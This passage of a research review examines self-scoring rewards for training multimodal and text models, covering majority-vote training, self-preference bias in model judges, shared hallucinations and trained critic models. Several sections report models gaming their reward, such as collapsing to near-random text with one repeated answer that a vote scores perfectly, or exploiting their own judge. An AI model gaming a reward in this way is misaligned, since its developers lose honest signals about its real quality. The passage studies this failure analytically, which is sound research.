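According to the formula, the last row should match the frequency row, and entropy alone should give the model no training signal. Either the code applies the term differently or the results vary by several points between runs. Plain voting lowered scores on four of the five benchmarks, a result worth weighing against MM-UPT's.

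TTRV reports much larger gains. InternVL3-8B improved by an average of 29.0 points on eight image recognition datasets and 17.5 points on eight visual question datasets. However, the model's scores before training look too low, since on the visual questions it started about eight points below the 2B model from the same family. It may often have failed to answer in the expected format. If so, a reward for correct format alone could have produced part of the gain. Singh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the training recovers abilities that instruction tuning had weakened.

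Random rewards made InternVL2.5-4B worse on both datasets Singh and colleagues tried, so the content of the reward matters. Performance also fell in two of the 48 main tests. InternVL2.5-4B dropped from 23.4% to 13.3% on satellite images, where it was mostly wrong before training, and InternVL3-2B dropped from 17.0% to 11.1% on MME, a broad test of perception. The main experiments compare the trained models with their untrained versions and with other models such as GPT-4o, not with the same models trained on an answer key.

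### When longer training goes wrong

Text-only studies have followed training on votes for longer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes with training it on known answers, using the same algorithm and 32 responses per question. On two of three sets of maths problems, both methods reached the same peak performance. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, performance with votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while performance with known answers kept improving.

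After the decline, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. A vote gives this a perfect score because all the responses agree, but it would fail an answer match on nearly every question. Agreement also makes the advantages zero, so the reward no longer updates the model.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings they could find. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports training several models for longer on votes, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems remained stable.

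The number of training questions seems to affect stability. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more learned to exploit the vote. Training on 32 problems improved scores on other tests even when nearly every vote was wrong. Their explanation is that a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without changing it much elsewhere. This may be why TTRV could gain from 20 images, and it suggests that those gains are weak evidence about the effects of training on thousands.

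A small amount of labelled data can limit the damage from self-scoring. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests using a small labelled set to decide when to stop training, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) adds true labels for selected questions. Both approaches still need correct answers, but far fewer than rule-based checks do.

### Why many wrong votes can cancel out

The chart example treats each question separately, but one update combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes matter mainly when they push the model in the same direction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a text-only model, once with votes and once with known answers, using the same maths questions at every step.

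In the first batch, 76 questions with usable training signals had a wrong majority answer. The vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of these, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong votes.

A test on a smaller model compared random errors with systematic ones at the same error rate. Randomly flipping 20% of the correct labels left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the original and new directions to 0.29. This suggests that voting would be a poor way to score a model that misreads small print in the same way on every chart, though the experiments didn't include images.

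After 20 steps, training with the answer key still gave better results on MATH-500 than training with votes. Accuracy on single responses rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. The most common answer among 64 responses was correct for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training with votes and 84.5% after training with the key. Training with votes therefore made the model give its most common answer more consistently, but did much less to change which answer was most common.

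*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that removing a direction common to many problems prevented collapse and adding it back caused collapse again, which supports the emphasis on shared directions. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors accumulated slightly faster across steps than independent errors would, so their finding that votes and labels agree at each step is compatible with the failures in longer runs.

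### Self-judgement against a rule

Direct comparisons of rule-based checks with self-generated rewards other than votes also come mainly from work on text. In a study by He and colleagues, models had to solve Countdown puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can check each solution exactly. The study trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles with three rewards: the program's check, the model's own verdict on its solution, and a measure of the model's confidence.

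Self-judgement worked much better than confidence. Its agreement with the program's check fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judge, then recovered to above 50%. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. These puzzles favour self-judgement because checking a sum is far easier than finding it, whereas a model can't check a visual detail it has missed.

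In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) base the reward on the probability that an evaluator answers yes to questions such as whether an answer is correct. They report accuracy comparable to that from training with labels. The evaluator need not be the model being trained, so this result supports rewards based on yes-or-no questions more than it supports self-scoring.

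Confidence rewards have their own failures. He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards and found that rewarding the product of token probabilities made responses ever shorter, the same length bias as in CSR's likelihood score. Rewarding low entropy encouraged repetition. Results declined most slowly when the reward was based on votes or a measure called self-certainty.

### Matching the check to the task

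The available checks leave different errors in each task:

| Task | Rule-based check | Errors it leaves | Self-score | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box location | IoU with a labelled box | loose boxes above the threshold; mistakes in the labels | describe a region, then find it again from the description | a vase that the model calls a cup and then finds again as a cup |
| Visual mathematics | answer match | lucky guesses; misreadings that cancel out | majority vote, or answering again from a description | mistakes in most samples; answers leaked into the description |
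| Captioning | match with object labels | wrong colours, counts and relations; unlisted objects | yes-or-no questions, or similarity between words and image | omissions; objects that the scorer also mistakes |
| Video description | answer match on questions about the video | invented events that no question covers | choice between two descriptions | errors in both descriptions; a preference for long, vague text |

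For box location and mathematics, a rule checks most of what the user wants, so self-scoring is most useful when labels are missing. For captions and video descriptions, a rule can check only selected facts, and the rest requires some form of judgement.

Self-scoring and rule-based checks can also work together. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a small scoring layer on top of a frozen multimodal model, without human preference labels. Most changes to the training data brought no lasting improvement. Using the scorer improved results only when it had learned from lightweight verifiers' checks of the generating model's own captions and images.

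## Bias towards the model's own outputs

A model acting as judge may rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, a tendency called self-preference bias. Rule-based checks avoid this because they give the same result whichever model wrote the output. The bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. If a model prefers its own captions to a weaker model's 80% of the time, and careful human readers prefer them just as often, it has shown no bias.

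Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the score that judge A gives to a response r as

$$S_A(r) \approx Q(r) + b_A(r)$$

where Q is the response's true quality and b_A is the judge's bias towards it. A win rate mixes the two, so researchers need a separate estimate of quality.

Human labels don't fully isolate a judge's bias towards its own outputs. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 2,238 pairs in which people had chosen between an answer by GPT-4 and one by another model. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the choices in its favour but only 42.5% of those against it. Wataoka and colleagues treat the difference, 52 percentage points, as the bias. However, people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so the pairs it lost were probably closer calls, where an unbiased judge would also make more mistakes.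 *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges.

A weak judge can also look biased. Chen and colleagues measure bias as the win rate a model gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from three other models, which serve as "gold" judges. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion version. They conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that guesses at random gives itself a 50% win rate, so if the gold judges gave the smallest model 8%, guessing alone would produce a difference of 42 points.

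### Twelve models grade each other's captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested twelve multimodal models for this bias in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 pictures. Every model then graded every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which produced about 1.3 million grades in total. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-3-4B, DeepSeek-VL2, Phi-3.5-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, Molmo-7B-D and three generations of LLaVA.

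Their measure, the philautia score, uses the average grade Φ_ij that judge j gave to the captions of model i. It standardises these averages twice:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean over models}}{\text{s.d. over models}}, \qquad \tilde\phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean over judges}}{\text{s.d. over judges}}$$

The first step removes differences in how strict the judges are and how widely they spread their grades. The second removes differences in caption quality, as estimated by the whole panel. A model's philautia score is its final value for its own captions. For example, if a model gives itself 1.0 after the first step, and the average over all twelve judges is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its philautia score is (1.0 − 0.4) / 0.3 = 2.

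All twelve scores were positive, both with and without references. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen about once in 4,000 times, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing.

The size of the bias is harder to judge. With twelve judges, the philautia score can't exceed √11, or about 3.3, and InternVL2.5-8B scored 3.02. Its grades for itself stood out clearly because the other judges agreed closely, but they may have been only a little higher than the others' grades. A single unusual judge can also distort a score. LLaVA-1.5 graded Qwen2.5-VL's captions so harshly that it widened the spread of that model's grades. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's score rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

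The panel's grades are also an imperfect measure of quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro might detect details that smaller judges miss, in which case its higher grades for its own captions would be right. But Koyama and colleagues give an example where Gemini's caption misidentified some wood as beehives and included a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges graded the caption below their usual average, while Gemini gave it full marks. Gemini may have misread the picture in the same way when writing the caption and when grading it, rather than favoring its own text.

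Reference captions had no consistent effect:

| Model | Philautia score with references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

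Part of this may come from the formula. With a reference, all the judges compare the answer to the same text, which probably makes their grades more alike. A smaller spread raises the philautia score even if a model overrates itself by the same amount as before. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a reference answer like the one in SIMA's critic prompt removes the bias.

Some models also favoured outputs from related models. Four of the twelve models use a Qwen language model, and 9 of the 12 values between different members of this group were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector and some of its training data, so shared parts may explain the preference. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other strongly, and they have no known parts in common. If family bias is real, replacing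 the self-judge with another model from the same family would only partly remove the bias.

### Text-only judges on answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to match answers for quality before models judged them. Twenty text models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average grades differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged pairs of its own answer and an equal one by another model. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

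Because some judges change their choice when the order changes, the researchers also measured how often each judge picked a designated answer in equal pairs by other models. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the designated answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
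| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three had a bias near zero. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, chose almost entirely by position, keeping to the same answer in only about 1% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. A bias near zero therefore doesn't always mean that a model judges fairly. Thirteen models picked the better answer in at least 80 of 100 clearly unequal pairs. Of these, six favoured their own answers, four favoured the other model's, and three had a bias within 0.08 of zero.

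The "equal" pairs are not exactly equal in quality. The grades from GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the gap allowed between two answers in an equal pair. When grades are this noisy, the answer from the generally stronger model still tends to be slightly better than the one it is matched with, so some of the apparent bias in strong models may be accurate judgement. Three human experts agreed with the labels of equal or unequal 79.8% of the time, on cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

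Subtracting the second rate, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove general preferences for a style, although they say it does. In a pair of answers by two other models, either answer is equally likely to be the designated one, so the rate is half the share of pairs in which the judge sticks to its choice, and it never exceeds 0.5. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them would pick its own answers more often, and the subtraction would leave most of that preference in place.

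Their results by type of task are not reliable. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has an overall bias of 0.124, but biases of 0.34, 0.47 and 0.54 on three types that make up 86% of the questions. No result on the remaining questions could bring the average down to 0.124.

### Method or modality

One study found that every judge favoured its own outputs, while the other found that nearly half disfavoured theirs. The studies differ in more than their use of images. Koyama and colleagues averaged grades for short captions and compared each judge with a panel of twelve. Yang and colleagues used forced choices between longer answers and relied on two outside models to determine which answers were equal in quality.

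The choice of models may matter as much. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek have models in both studies. Among the thirteen capable judges in the text-only study, all of their models either favoured their own outputs or had a bias score near zero. The four judges biased against their own outputs came from Anthropic, Meta, Tencent and Moonshot AI, which have no models on the multimodal panel. A multimodal panel that included Anthropic's Claude might therefore have produced a negative score too.

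Images could still add to this bias, because a model that misreads a picture when it writes can misread it again when it judges. A text-only question, such as how to clean a showerhead, leaves less room for this repeated error. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to test the same models on both kinds of task under one protocol. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes judge biases in multimodal models as underexplored. For now, differences in method and choice of models seem enough to explain much of the disagreement.

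### When every candidate comes from the same model

In most of the training methods covered so far, the judge never compares its own output with another model's. It wrote all the candidates. For two of its own answers, the formula from Chen and colleagues gives

$$S(r_1) - S(r_2) = Q(r_1) - Q(r_2) + b(r_1) - b(r_2)$$

If the model adds the same bonus to the score of everything it wrote, the bonus cancels when those scores are compared with each other, so it has no effect on DPO or GRPO. It can still affect a method with a fixed cut-off, such as RLAIF-V.

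A judge's preference for familiar, probable wording can change how it ranks the model's own answers, because some of them are more probable than others. Suppose an accurate caption has a quality of 0.7 and an average token probability of 0.6, while a caption that mentions a cup that isn't in the image has a quality of 0.6 and an average token probability of 0.8. If the judge adds half the natural logarithm of the average probability to each quality score, the accurate caption gets 0.44 and the other gets 0.49, so the judge prefers the inaccurate one. Adding a bonus of 0.2 to both captions because the model wrote them doesn't change the ranking.

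Whether self-preference matters for self-critic rewards therefore depends on its cause. If judges favour text because they recognise it as their own, comparing only their own candidates should remove most of the problem, but if they favour it because they assign it high probability, the problem remains.

### Evidence for familiar wording

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(r_t)\Big)$$

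N is the number of tokens, and P(r_t) is the probability the judge assigns to token r_t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25, and if every token has a probability of 0.5, it is 2. CSR's likelihood score R_T equals PPL^(−N), so it measures the same familiarity without correcting for length.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with human ones. Four of six open models from 2023, including both versions of Vicuna, favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not they had written one of the answers. The judges' own text usually had a lower perplexity, which could by itself make them appear to prefer it.

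Newer work supports part of this explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates how much more support judges give to answers from models in their own family. When the analysis also accounts for how probable the judge finds each answer, the estimated effect falls 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. According to the paper, this drop doesn't establish a cause. Something else could make an answer both more predictable and better, and adding a variable to this kind of model can change its coefficients even without a causal link.

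*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that familiarity does not fully explain the bias. Judges still favoured their own outputs among the quarter with the lowest perplexity. The ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. However, a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own answers may have had the lowest perplexities within it.

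The same paper finds that recognition clearly separates stronger from weaker self-preference. An older experiment in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had a similar result. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 correctly recognised its own news summaries in 85% of cases, up from 27%, and preferred them in 85%, up from 30%. Much of the increase in preference came from fewer ambiguous verdicts, which fell from 58% to 9%. Among clear verdicts, the share favouring its own summaries rose from 72% to 94%.

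Recognition and familiarity probably both contribute, so only part of the bias should cancel in self-critic training. How much remains is uncertain, because these experiments mainly compare text by different models, and answers from one model are likely to differ less in perplexity. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even a small preference can have a large effect when the candidates' scores would otherwise be close.

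SIMA provides weak evidence that a judge can instead favour less probable text. Its judge tended to favour the first answer, which may have been because it preferred sampled text, and sampled text is normally less probable than greedy text.

When a model does score familiar wording higher, its stated judgement already partly reflects likelihood, so adding a likelihood term would count familiarity twice. The training update then makes the familiar wording more probable, which raises its score further in the next round.

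### A claim about preference collapse

*Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) argues that judgement by another model is the greater danger, and that self-judgement gives "near-complete immunity". The experiments adjust an agent's preferences among 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step, without training the model's weights. DeepSeek-chat answers each task twice, once with a strategy drawn at random according to these preferences and once with the step-by-step strategy, and GPT-4o picks the better answer. A win multiplies the preference for the drawn strategy by 1.08, a loss multiplies it by 0.96, and the program then rescales all the preferences to add up to 1.

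The main result comes from a single run of 16 rounds. The step-by-step strategy ended with 48.4% of the weight, and Liu reports that the weights were 3.2 times as concentrated as with self-judgement. The published rule can't produce these figures, because even a strategy that starts with one-eleventh of the weight and wins all 16 rounds reaches only about 26%. Liu measures concentration as the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, which would be about 0.57 in that case. The paper gives 1.464 for GPT-4o and 0.716 even for random verdicts.

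The design also provides little evidence about images. It included eight text tasks and eight "visual" ones, but most experiments described the visual tasks in words. One set of ten runs showed real images to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, but the answers came from DeepSeek-chat, which can't process images.

The evidence for immunity is that earlier practice on one kind of task had exactly zero effect on the final weights for the other in 29 of 30 runs with self-judgement. Every round draws a strategy at random and changes its weight, so two separate runs should almost never end with identical weights. The exact zeros more likely mean the program made no updates, perhaps because it couldn't parse the verdicts.

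Liu's follow-up paper, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), repeated the GPT-4o experiment. The effect had been strong in eight runs in May but was exactly zero in eight runs in June. It returned with a different API provider. Liu attributes this to an unannounced update to GPT-4o, but a faulty connection would produce the same pattern. Liu also concedes that self-judgement may have looked stable because the judge couldn't tell the answers apart.

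The first paper gives inconsistent totals. The number of repetitions is 66, 80 or 85 in different places, and the number of model calls ranges from 13,000 to 38,000. Its link to the archived code is a placeholder, and its reference list appears to credit a well-known paper on self-play fine-tuning to the wrong authors. Neither paper is good evidence that self-judgement is safer or that images make bias worse.

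### Remedies

Combining several judges is the remedy with the most data for images. Koyama and colleagues trained a weighted combination of five models to match human ratings of captions. Its philautia score was 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Some of this improvement follows from the definition, since the score measures distance from the panel's average and a combination of panel members will usually be closer to that average. Correlation with human ratings is a better test, and it hardly changed, rising from 56.1 to 56.4 on one dataset and falling from 61.5 to 59.0 on another. The combination also needs human ratings and four additional models, so it loses most of the resource savings of a self-critic.

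Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by changing only the prompt. Their judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chooses the answer that wins on most of them. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% in four models that had favoured their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three averaged a reduction of only about 10–19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly. The method would be easy to use in self-critic training, but the researchers did not test it on several answers from one model.

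Rewriting the answers before judging reduces the effect of familiar wording more directly. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. The excess win rate that Llama-3.1-8B gave itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. For image descriptions, a rewriting model that can't see the picture might add or drop a visual detail. RLAIF-V also removes familiar phrasing, because its judge sees short questions instead of the original sentence.

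Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's verdict less weight when the text has a low perplexity for that judge, but they didn't test this. The cooling factor in SR-MCR's main text works similarly, although its test measured accuracy rather than bias.

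## Hallucinations the judge shares, and attempts to train a better judge

A judge with no self-preference bias can still approve a hallucination if it misreads the picture in the same way as the generator. When one model does both jobs, it uses the same vision encoder for each. If the encoder turns a vase into nearly the same vectors as a cup, the language decoder has little basis for rejecting the word "cup", whatever the wording of the prompt. The decoder's learned word patterns can add to the error by making "a bowl and a cup" plausible both when it writes the phrase and when it judges it.

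### What shared errors do to the training data

Suppose a model writes 100 captions and 40 of them contain an error. The judge accepts 90% of the correct captions, which is 54 out of 60. The quality of the accepted set then depends on how many wrong captions also pass:

| Wrong captions the judge accepts | Correct captions accepted | Wrong captions accepted | Share of accepted captions that are correct |
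|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| 80% | 54 | 32 | 63% |

Without a judge, 60% of the captions would be correct, so the judge that accepts 80% of the wrong ones hardly helps. Real models probably fall between these two cases. Wang and Lai's models answered yes for 38–56% of the objects they had invented, though these figures are for single objects, not whole captions.

The more lenient judge also produces worse preference pairs. If a judge's verdicts on a correct and a wrong caption are independent, the stricter judge accepts only the correct caption in 63% of pairs and only the wrong one in 3%. For the more lenient judge, the figures are 18% and 8%, so it can rank far fewer pairs, and it ranks 31% of those the wrong way round.

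Training also changes which errors are left. Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong captions contain errors from language habits, of which the judge accepts 10%, and 20 contain errors of perception, of which it accepts 90%. The judge then accepts half of all wrong captions. If training corrects every error from language habits, the judge accepts 90% of the wrong captions that remain, even though its acceptance rate for each kind of error hasn't changed. The share of all captions that it accepts rises from 74% to 90%, but only 80% are correct. Further training gets little signal for correcting the remaining errors, because the judge rejects only two of those 20 captions.

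### How accurately models judge

In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 1,250 pairs of answers about images, with human-checked labels for the better answer. They chose 932 of the pairs because other models had failed on them. Four small models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, each judged a large pool of existing pairs three times, and the researchers kept the 3,785 pairs that all four misjudged. Human checkers then discarded three-quarters of these, for reasons such as a wrong label, two wrong answers or a poor image. So when several models disagree with a label, the label may be wrong.

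Many larger models also failed on the remaining pairs. The table includes newer results from *PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (used in the selection) | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.6 | 25.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
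| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.9 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 85.2 | 74.4 |

Pixtral-12B was not used to select the pairs, yet it chose the worse answer in three-quarters of the hallucination pairs. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks. If errors were specific to each model, pairs that four small models misjudged would not be unusually hard for others. Replacing the self-judge with another model therefore removes only some of the shared errors.

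Gemini's score on the hallucination pairs improved by 13 points between the two Pro versions. Qwen's 7B model improved by 35 points, but the benchmark's selection had targeted the older version, and the newer one still scored close to chance. Xiong and colleagues report an overall score of 74.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but weighting its category scores by the number of pairs gives 78.6.

Li and colleagues also sorted judging failures by type of error. When an answer was wrong about whether an object was present, GPT-4o-mini chose the worse answer in 67.9% of pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B failed on 80.9% of pairs with recognition errors, such as misread text or positions, and on 74.1% of pairs with counting errors. The 72B version failed on 55.9% of the counting pairs. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

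They conclude that perception limits judges more than reasoning does. But much of this contrast comes from how the pairs were selected, because the small models filtered the general and hallucination pairs but not the reasoning pairs. GPT-4o also drafted the labels for the reasoning pairs, which could partly explain its high score on them.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments raised GPT-4o's average over the three categories from 60.3% to 62.7%, but five votes lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Consistent errors would produce such drops, because voting reinforces whichever verdict the judge gives more often.

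Comparing pairs of answers doesn't show how often a judge accepts a single wrong answer. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring this, because it tests whether models can tell if one answer is correct. The benchmark contains 4,471 answers from models of various sizes, covering more than 500 kinds of task. GPT-4o labelled the answers with the aid of the tasks' reference answers. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the labels 90.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 77.7% and Gemma-3-4B 54.6%.

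When tested as a judge, GPT-4o agreed with its own labels only 83.0% of the time. The tested judges apparently didn't have the reference answers, which may explain much of the 17% disagreement. A model that judges fairly well with reference answers can do clearly worse without them.

Two judges with an accuracy of about 78%, like that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could accept sets of captions with very different error rates. In the example with 60 correct and 40 wrong captions, a judge that accepts 57 correct and 19 wrong ones is 78% accurate, and 25% of the captions it accepts are wrong. A judge that accepts 38 correct captions and no wrong ones is equally accurate. To assess a judge for training, a developer needs to know how often it accepts correct captions and how often it accepts wrong ones.

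Zeng and colleagues also tested whether models could pick the better of two answers, using quality scores from GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 93.9% of pairs with a low-scoring and a high-scoring answer, but only 71.6% of pairs with a medium-scoring and a high-scoring answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 50.7% of the medium-high pairs. Several answers sampled from one model are often close in quality, so these harder pairs are probably a better guide to self-critic training. The quality scores look noisy, though, because eight of the nine models were less accurate on low-high pairs than on low-medium pairs.

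### Judging one's own answers

These benchmarks mainly test how well a model judges answers from other models. A self-critic has to find its own errors, and there is less evidence on how well models do that.

In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions from eight benchmarks, then evaluate its own solution and give a final answer. This self-check lowered accuracy on seven of the eight benchmarks, and the average fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. On AI2D, which has questions about diagrams, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 71.9%. The prompt included a hint that the solution might contain an error, and following that hint may have caused some of the drop. After GRPO training on correct answers alone, the self-check still lowered the average, but only by 1.2 points.

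In a test from the PhyCritic paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote up to 32 answers to each question about robots and physical tasks, and a judge picked one through knockout comparisons. PhyCritic, a specially trained judge, raised accuracy from 54.3% to 60.8%. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged its own answers, accuracy rose much less or not at all.

Neither result proves that a model judges its own answers worse than other models' answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scored only 51.6% on the PhyCritic paper's test of other models' answers about physical tasks. A direct comparison would give one judge both its own answers and other models' answers, with errors that are equally hard to detect.

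### Training on examples of judgement

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author as PhyCritic, aims to improve the judge directly by fine-tuning the 7B and 72B versions of LLaVA-OneVision on 113,000 examples of judgement, covering 46,000 images. About 73,000 examples grade a single answer, with grades and explanations by GPT-4o. The other 40,000 compare two answers, with preferences from GPT-4V or people and reasons written by GPT-4o.

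Li and colleagues tested the trained 7B judge on the part of VL-RewardBench where they could extract a grade from its output. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points, to 52.9%, when the judge graded answers one at a time, and by 9.2 points, to 47.4%, when it compared them. Grading was 9.1 points more accurate than comparing on the hallucination pairs, but less accurate on reasoning. This is some evidence that, for hallucinations, grading works better than the forced choices that SIMA and ISR-DPO use.

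Xiong and colleagues then used LLaVA-Critic to choose training data for other models. The model in training generates several answers, and the critic compares every pair in both orders, which takes 20 comparisons for five answers. DPO then trains the model on the answers with the highest and lowest total scores. They report better results than with a reward model trained on human feedback. LLaVA-Critic is an external verifier here because the DPO updates don't change it.

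*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) uses one model as both critic and generator. One version starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trains on 40,000 examples of judgement. Another starts from ThinkLite-VL-7B, which had already been trained on reasoning. According to the paper, learning to judge also makes the model better at answering, and the version trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B matches or surpasses other 7B reasoning models. This is possible because the critic and generator share weights, so training one also changes the other. Learning from supplied examples of judgement is different from using the model's own verdicts as rewards, but it can improve a self-critic before that stage begins.

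### Answering before judging

PhyCritic requires the judge to solve the problem before it compares two answers. Training starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and has two stages. In an 80-step warm-up, GRPO rewards correct answers to 800 questions about videos of robots and physical tasks. For the next 300 steps, the model writes its own answer to a question, then uses it as a reference to decide which of two answers from other models is better. Training uses 3,258 such pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the right verdict, 0.2 to the judge's own answer being correct and 0.1 to the format.

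Judging accuracy rose from 51.6% to 68.0% on a new benchmark of 225 pairs about physical tasks. It also rose from 54.3% to 58.6% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, although training contained no general image questions. The model's own answers improved too, from 54.3% to 63.9% on CosmosReason1-Bench, a test of physical reasoning. A version trained only as a critic, without the warm-up, reached 57.1% on that test, which gives some support to the claim in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* that training a judge can improve a generator.

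Most of the gain in judging doesn't depend on the judge answering first. Without that step, accuracy on the new benchmark was 64.4%, a difference of eight pairs out of 225. When only the reward for the judge's own answer was removed, accuracy was 65.8%. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

Xiong and colleagues found a strong statistical link between whether the judge answers a question correctly and whether its verdict is correct. They take this as support for having the judge solve the problem before judging, but a wrong answer can mislead it. If a model misreads a chart and answers 40, another answer of 40 will look right to it and the correct answer, 35, will look wrong. In self-critic training, the candidates come from the same model, so this would reinforce a mistake the model often makes, much as a majority vote does.

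PhyCritic avoids this problem in its own training because the correct verdicts come from known answers. Xiong and colleagues also used the finished judge to choose DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which worked better than using random pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The judge and the model being trained started from the same weights but were separate models by then.

### Inserting and repairing errors

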